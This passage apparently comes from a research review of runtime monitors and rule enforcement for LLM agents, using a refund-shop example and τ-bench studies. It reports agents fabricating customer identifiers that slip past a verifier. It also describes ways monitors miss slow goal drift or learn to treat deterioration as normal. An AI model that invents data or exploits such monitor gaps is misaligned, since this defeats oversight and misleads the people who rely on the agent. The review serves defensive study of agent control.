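The thresholds don't adapt to the workers. When Knowlton and colleagues replaced the small workers with GPT-5.4, average entropy fell from 0.95 to 0.06, while the system's accuracy stayed about the same. The entropy check would therefore rarely trigger. With a stronger model that makes consistent mistakes, the shop might need a lower entropy threshold or a different check.

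HASSUM adds substantial overhead even when it accepts the first reply, because it always needs four extra samples. Stricter thresholds improved accuracy up to a point but led to more repeated prompts. In one run, the orchestrator used up its whole allowance on a side question and never returned to the original one. Knowlton and colleagues ran most configurations only once and did not report the total overhead of the extra checks.

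### Whether gradual deterioration can become normal

Updating a monitor may fix an outdated model, but if an agent slowly gets worse and the monitor keeps learning from its behaviour, the monitor could come to treat the worse behaviour as normal. This matters most for monitors that look for unusual runs. TriCEGAR periodically adds newer traces to its model, so a bad sequence of tool calls could gradually become likely enough to stop triggering an anomaly alarm. Koohestani and colleagues didn't test whether this happens.

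The available evidence is indirect. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) added gradually increasing errors to the sensor readings of simulated robots. A neural network predicted the next readings, and detectors compared its prediction errors with a baseline recorded before the drift began. The detectors almost never raised an alarm below a certain drift rate and almost always did above it. The slower drifts were also smaller at the end of the test, so the results don't show whether the detectors missed them because they were slow or because they were small.

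The detectors also missed errors that regularly rose and fell, even when those errors were large. At one drift rate, a fragile one-legged robot fell after 25 steps on average, before any detector raised an alarm. The detectors' baselines stayed fixed, so these failures show that gradual change can go undetected even when the monitor doesn't learn from it.

Dubey found a similar weakness in monitors for LLM agents. The monitors detected abrupt changes of goal in 66% to 86% of cases on four of five datasets, but slow goal drift evaded every monitor that scored how surprising each step was, because each small change was predictable from the steps before it. These monitors also did not learn during use, so this isn't a direct test of the problem.

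A monitor that estimates the chance of a defined harm is more likely to detect deterioration. If more refunds end in unapproved payments, updating the counts should raise the estimated risk, but old data can delay the increase. Suppose the shop has recorded 1,000 visits to the normal state, 20% of which became risky, and the rate then rises to 40%. After another 100 visits, the combined estimate is only 21.8%. The chain then gives a 7.7% chance of harm from the normal state, when the true chance is 17%.

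A sliding window, which discards old data, would react sooner. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) uses sliding windows in its adaptive monitor. It also cites a simulation of 847 workflows in which gradual drift reduced task success by 42%, with a median onset after 73 interactions. But a monitor that compares only consecutive recent periods can miss slow change. If the alarm requires a two-point increase over the previous week, a harm rate that rises by one percentage point a week could go from 7% to 17% in ten weeks without triggering it.

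The monitor's interventions can also make the agent look safer than it is. Suppose the shop has seen 100 risky refunds, 30 of which led directly to an unapproved payment. It starts warning the payment agent, and the next 200 risky refunds all return to normal. If the monitor adds these to the same counts, its estimate of the direct chance of harm falls from 30% to 10%, and its estimate of the chance of staying safe from the risky state rises from 65% to 88%. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor would stop giving the warnings that had prevented the harm. The shop should therefore record each intervention and estimate these probabilities separately for runs with and without one.

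To detect gradual deterioration, the shop should also keep a fixed reference set of human-checked traces and test both the old and updated models on new labelled cases. It can let the monitor learn how often refunds become risky, but it should keep forbidding unapproved payments, however common they become.

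## Why blocking unsafe steps may not produce safe, completed tasks

A monitor that blocks unapproved payments protects a shop's money. But if a customer is owed a refund, the payment agent still has to find a permitted way to pay it after the monitor blocks its first attempt. A count of blocked actions doesn't show whether the agent eventually paid the refund.

The safe success rate (SSR) does. It is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking any rule:

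$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,(1-v_i),$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if task $i$ ended correctly and $v_i$ is 1 if the agent broke at least one rule along the way. If the shop receives 1,000 requests, resolves 700 correctly and breaks a rule in 150 of those, its safe success rate is 55%.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured safe success for agents with a checker that rejects forbidden actions. The checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings.

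### The verifier-tax experiment

They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, three times each, with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model worked in three arrangements:

- In the unprotected version, the model called tools directly.
- In "Triad", a planner chose the next step, an actor turned it into a tool call, and a verifier accepted or rejected the call before it ran.
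- "Triad-Safety" was the same, except that the verifier's prompt also contained the company's rules.

One LLM played all three roles, so the verifier probably tended to miss the same problems the actor missed. After a rejection, the actor read the reason and tried again. If the verifier rejected three proposals in one turn, the system carried out the third anyway, so, unlike Agent-C, it could not guarantee compliance.

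A separate program then audited the logs. It looked for changes made to a customer's records before the agent had verified the customer's identity, irreversible actions taken without clear consent, and information the agent had made up, such as a customer number.

| Model and tasks | Completed, unprotected | Safe success, unprotected | Completed, Triad-Safety | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
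| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The unprotected agents did no better on safe success in any row, so enforcement did not cause the low rates. The largest increase with enforcement, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, was from one safe success in 150 runs to seven, which could be chance. The total share of tasks completed, safely or not, barely changed.

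The measurable drawback of the two Triad versions was extra computation. They used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, an overhead the paper calls the "verifier tax". Part of it comes from the planner, which ran on every turn. Sah and colleagues didn't test a planner without a verifier, so the verifier's share is unknown.

### Why intercepting 94% was not enough

The more forbidden actions an agent attempts, the more likely the checker is to miss at least one. If the agent attempts ten and the checker independently catches each with probability 0.94, it catches all ten only about 54% of the time. But this effect was too small to explain the results, because the verifier intervened about 1.2 times per run on average. With one or two attempts per task, a 94% interception rate would keep 88% to 94% of tasks free of violations.

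The main problem in retail was invented identifiers. The audit found made-up information in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In the published example, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up a placeholder name and postcode, and the simulated shop accepted them. Dantas and colleagues describe such inventions as a way around blocked actions, but this example doesn't support that, because the agent was unprotected and had no block to get around.

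The verifier's instructions required it to approve every search for a customer's identity, because an agent has to search before it can know who the customer is. This left a gap through which an invented name could enter the system.

Sah and colleagues report the 94.1% interception rate only for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and it apparently excludes these inventions. Even if every unprotected run contained one, more than 90% of the 690 protected runs must have contained one too. For those to be the 6% that got through, the verifier would have had to reject about 10,000 proposals, but it rejected only about 2,500 in the whole study. The verifier therefore caught most of the violations it was checking for, while the audit also counted a common violation that the verifier's instructions allowed.

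Sah and colleagues propose a check in ordinary code that rejects any identifier missing from the session's earlier tool results. Elkoussy and Perez similarly require names and numbers in an answer to come from a tool's output. In the refund shop, the payment tool could accept a customer number only from a verified login.

The audit may also be too strict. The paper describes one run of an airline task, by GPT-OSS-20B with Triad-Safety, as a safe success. The verifier blocked a forbidden refund, and the agent explained the policy and transferred the customer to a person. But the reported safe success rate for this model and arrangement on the airline tasks is 0.0%. Either the example comes from a different run, or the audit found a violation that the paper's description omits.

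### Retries and task length

According to Sah and colleagues, agents failed to find a safe alternative after nearly 85% of interventions and then looped or stalled. In 28 runs, the verifier rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of these runs succeeded.

The 85% needs a comparison, because these agents failed most of their tasks anyway:

| What happened during the run | Tasks completed |
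|---|---|
| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

A rejection alone was associated with a drop of less than three points, and part of that drop may occur because harder tasks lead to more rejections. Most of the blocked agents would probably have failed anyway. Tool errors, such as calls in the wrong format, were associated with a larger drop.

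Raising the conversation limit from 10 to 30 turns increased the unprotected GLM-4-9B's completion rate on the airline tasks from 14.7% to 28.7%. GPT-OSS-20B gained almost nothing after 15 turns. In a separate retail test with GPT-OSS-20B, doubling the limit from 15 to 30 turns raised completion from 3.2% to 5.2%, and extending it to 80 brought no further gain. Extra turns helped a slow agent finish, but safe success stayed near zero at every limit.

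Dantas and colleagues suggest that blocks could do more damage in long tasks because an LLM may have seen few conversations in training that contain a refused action. It would then be more likely to make a mistake after a block, and each mistake would take it further from familiar situations. In imitation learning theory, the number of mistakes in a task with $T$ steps and an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$ instead of $\varepsilon T$. They call this a hypothesis, and none of the studies they reviewed tests it. The table shows a small drop after a rejection, which gives the hypothesis little support, at least for short tasks.

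### Why Agent-C had the opposite result

Kamath and colleagues also used τ-bench, and their "utility" measures the same thing as safe success. Agent-C, which discards a forbidden call and has the LLM generate another, raised utility for all five models they tested. The smallest, Qwen3-8B, is about the size of GLM-4-9B, and its utility rose from 11.3% to 42.1% on retail tasks and from 12.0% to 39.3% on airline tasks.

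The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | The Verifier Tax | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B | Qwen3 (8B to 32B), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Checker | The agent's own LLM, with rules in English | A constraint solver, with hand-written formulas |
| If every attempt fails | The last call runs anyway | The call doesn't run, and the LLM gets an error message |
| Customer's consent | The audit looks for it in the log | The agent records it with an extra tool |
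| Simulated customer | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Violations | Include invented identifiers | Calls that break a formula |

The opposite results could come from the models, the checker or the response to a violation. Kamath and colleagues ran other comparisons that help separate the effect of the checker from that of the response.

One experiment changed how Agent-C responded to a forbidden call, keeping Qwen3-8B and the formulas the same. Agent-C resent the whole prompt instead of going back to the point where the call went wrong. Utility was 36.5% on retail tasks and 36.7% on airline tasks, still about three times the unprotected level. Another experiment used AgentSpec with rules that only rejected a call and returned an error message, which raised Qwen3-8B's retail utility to 29.4%. Blocking alone can therefore raise safe completion, although generating a replacement helps further.

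The checker made a larger difference. DynaGuard, an LLM trained to judge whether text complies with a written policy, rejected calls in the same way as AgentSpec. With DynaGuard, Qwen3-8B's retail utility was 7.2%, lower than with no protection. On airline tasks it was 16.8%, compared with 26.7% for AgentSpec. This suggests an unreliable checker was a large part of the problem in the verifier-tax experiment too. However, Kamath and colleagues wrote the formal rules and scored compliance with formal rules, which favors the formal checkers.

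A more decisive test would keep Sah and colleagues' models, tasks, simulated customer and audit, and replace only the LLM verifier with Agent-C's formulas and a rule about where identifiers come from. If safe success rose far above 5%, the verifier was the main problem. If it stayed low, the cause would be the models or the strict audit. Running GPT-5 in the same set-up would help to distinguish between these two causes, but neither team ran either test.

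### Tests with newer models

Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the 94% and 5% figures. Three later papers study related questions on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four short programs that check a proposed change against an airline's database before it is made. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

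Blocking raised completion here because τ²-bench checks the final state of the database, and the airline's tools carry out forbidden changes without an error message. An unprotected agent can therefore spoil the final state unnoticed. Blocking brought no gain in a smaller test on retail tasks, where the tools themselves refuse many forbidden changes.

The checks varied greatly in quality. The cancellation check produced nearly all of the improvement, and all 161 of its blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage check's 42 blocks were correct. Blocked agents also didn't always recover. On one task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly ran into the same block and failed all five attempts.

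Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested rules written in Lean on five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They compared a bare message that the call had not run with a message that also named the broken rule and gave a hint:

| | No enforcement | Bare refusal | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs in which an LLM judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
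| Refused actions later carried out properly | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

The drop in completion after bare refusals was statistically significant, while the drop with hints was not. Hints also reduced retries. The 2-billion-parameter model made 1.9 attempts per refused action without hints and 1.4 with them. Some of the refused actions should never happen, so the low figures in the last row don't necessarily indicate poor recovery.

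The table also implies that at least 63% of runs without enforcement (72.7% − 9.7%) both succeeded and passed the judge, as did at least 64% of runs with hints. Even the smallest model reached at least 34% without enforcement. These figures are far above 5%, so the result of Sah and colleagues doesn't hold for small models in general. The judge was the largest of the tested models and could have missed violations, so the true rates of safe success may be lower.

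The third paper, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), found no significant effect from its own enforcement checks.

Enforcement lowers completion when the rules also forbid legitimate actions. In a separate security test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change anything. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but the agents completed only 12.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at 75%. The small drop in safe tasks completed by AgentSpec's household robot may have a similar cause.

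When the system refuses a call that has a wrong detail, it could suggest a correction. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 such refusals, and a program found a permitted version of the call in 88 of them, usually by changing the refund destination to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections, so the test doesn't show whether the corrections would have helped them complete more tasks.

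### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of LLM agents. They rated the evidence as moderate for two of nine principal claims and very low for the other seven.

The ratings use an adapted version of GRADE, a rating method from medicine. Every claim starts at "high" and loses one level for each of these problems it has: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions far from real use, and too little data. The lowest level, "very low", means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one, not that the claim is false.

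Seven claims are rated "very low", the lowest level, including those about Agent-C's perfect compliance and ProbGuard's early warnings. Their results don't conflict, but the other three criteria all count against them. Because no claim can be rated lower, the ratings don't show which of the seven has the best support.

The starting level is also generous. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low", and Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer that standard to lower every rating by one level, which would change the two moderate ratings to low.

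One of the seven claims, that enforcement reduces safe success, is based only on the verifier-tax experiment. But safe success with Triad-Safety equaled the unprotected rate in one of the four comparisons and exceeded it in the other three. The claim therefore doesn't match its source, which is a more basic problem than low certainty. The narrower claim that blocking many forbidden actions doesn't ensure safe completion fits the data.

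The selection of studies has weaknesses too. One reviewer did the original screening in May 2026 and didn't keep the individual records. In September, the team repeated the searches, and three of the authors screened the 37 papers they found. The three mostly agreed, but the check exposed several problems:

- It found 11 relevant papers that the review lacked. Ten of them were already available in May, including Koohestani's AgentGuard. The team listed them but did not add them to the review.
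- It returned only 13 of the review's 38 studies.
- All three authors judged three of those 13 to be outside the review's scope, including nl2spec. One of the three was the reviewer who had originally included them.

The last problem affects one of the two moderate claims, that LLMs translate English into well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time. Three of the four studies cited for it were judged out of scope because they cover translation in general rather than agents.

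The review found almost no evidence about teams of agents. The two studies it covers on verifying multi-agent systems each combine the whole system into a single model, and neither examines what a group of agents could achieve by cooperating. Its comparison of verification overhead lists no test of AgentSpec or ProbGuard with more than one agent. It is therefore unclear what would happen in the refund shop when the reviewer, the researcher and the orchestrator all have to react to a monitor blocking the payment agent.
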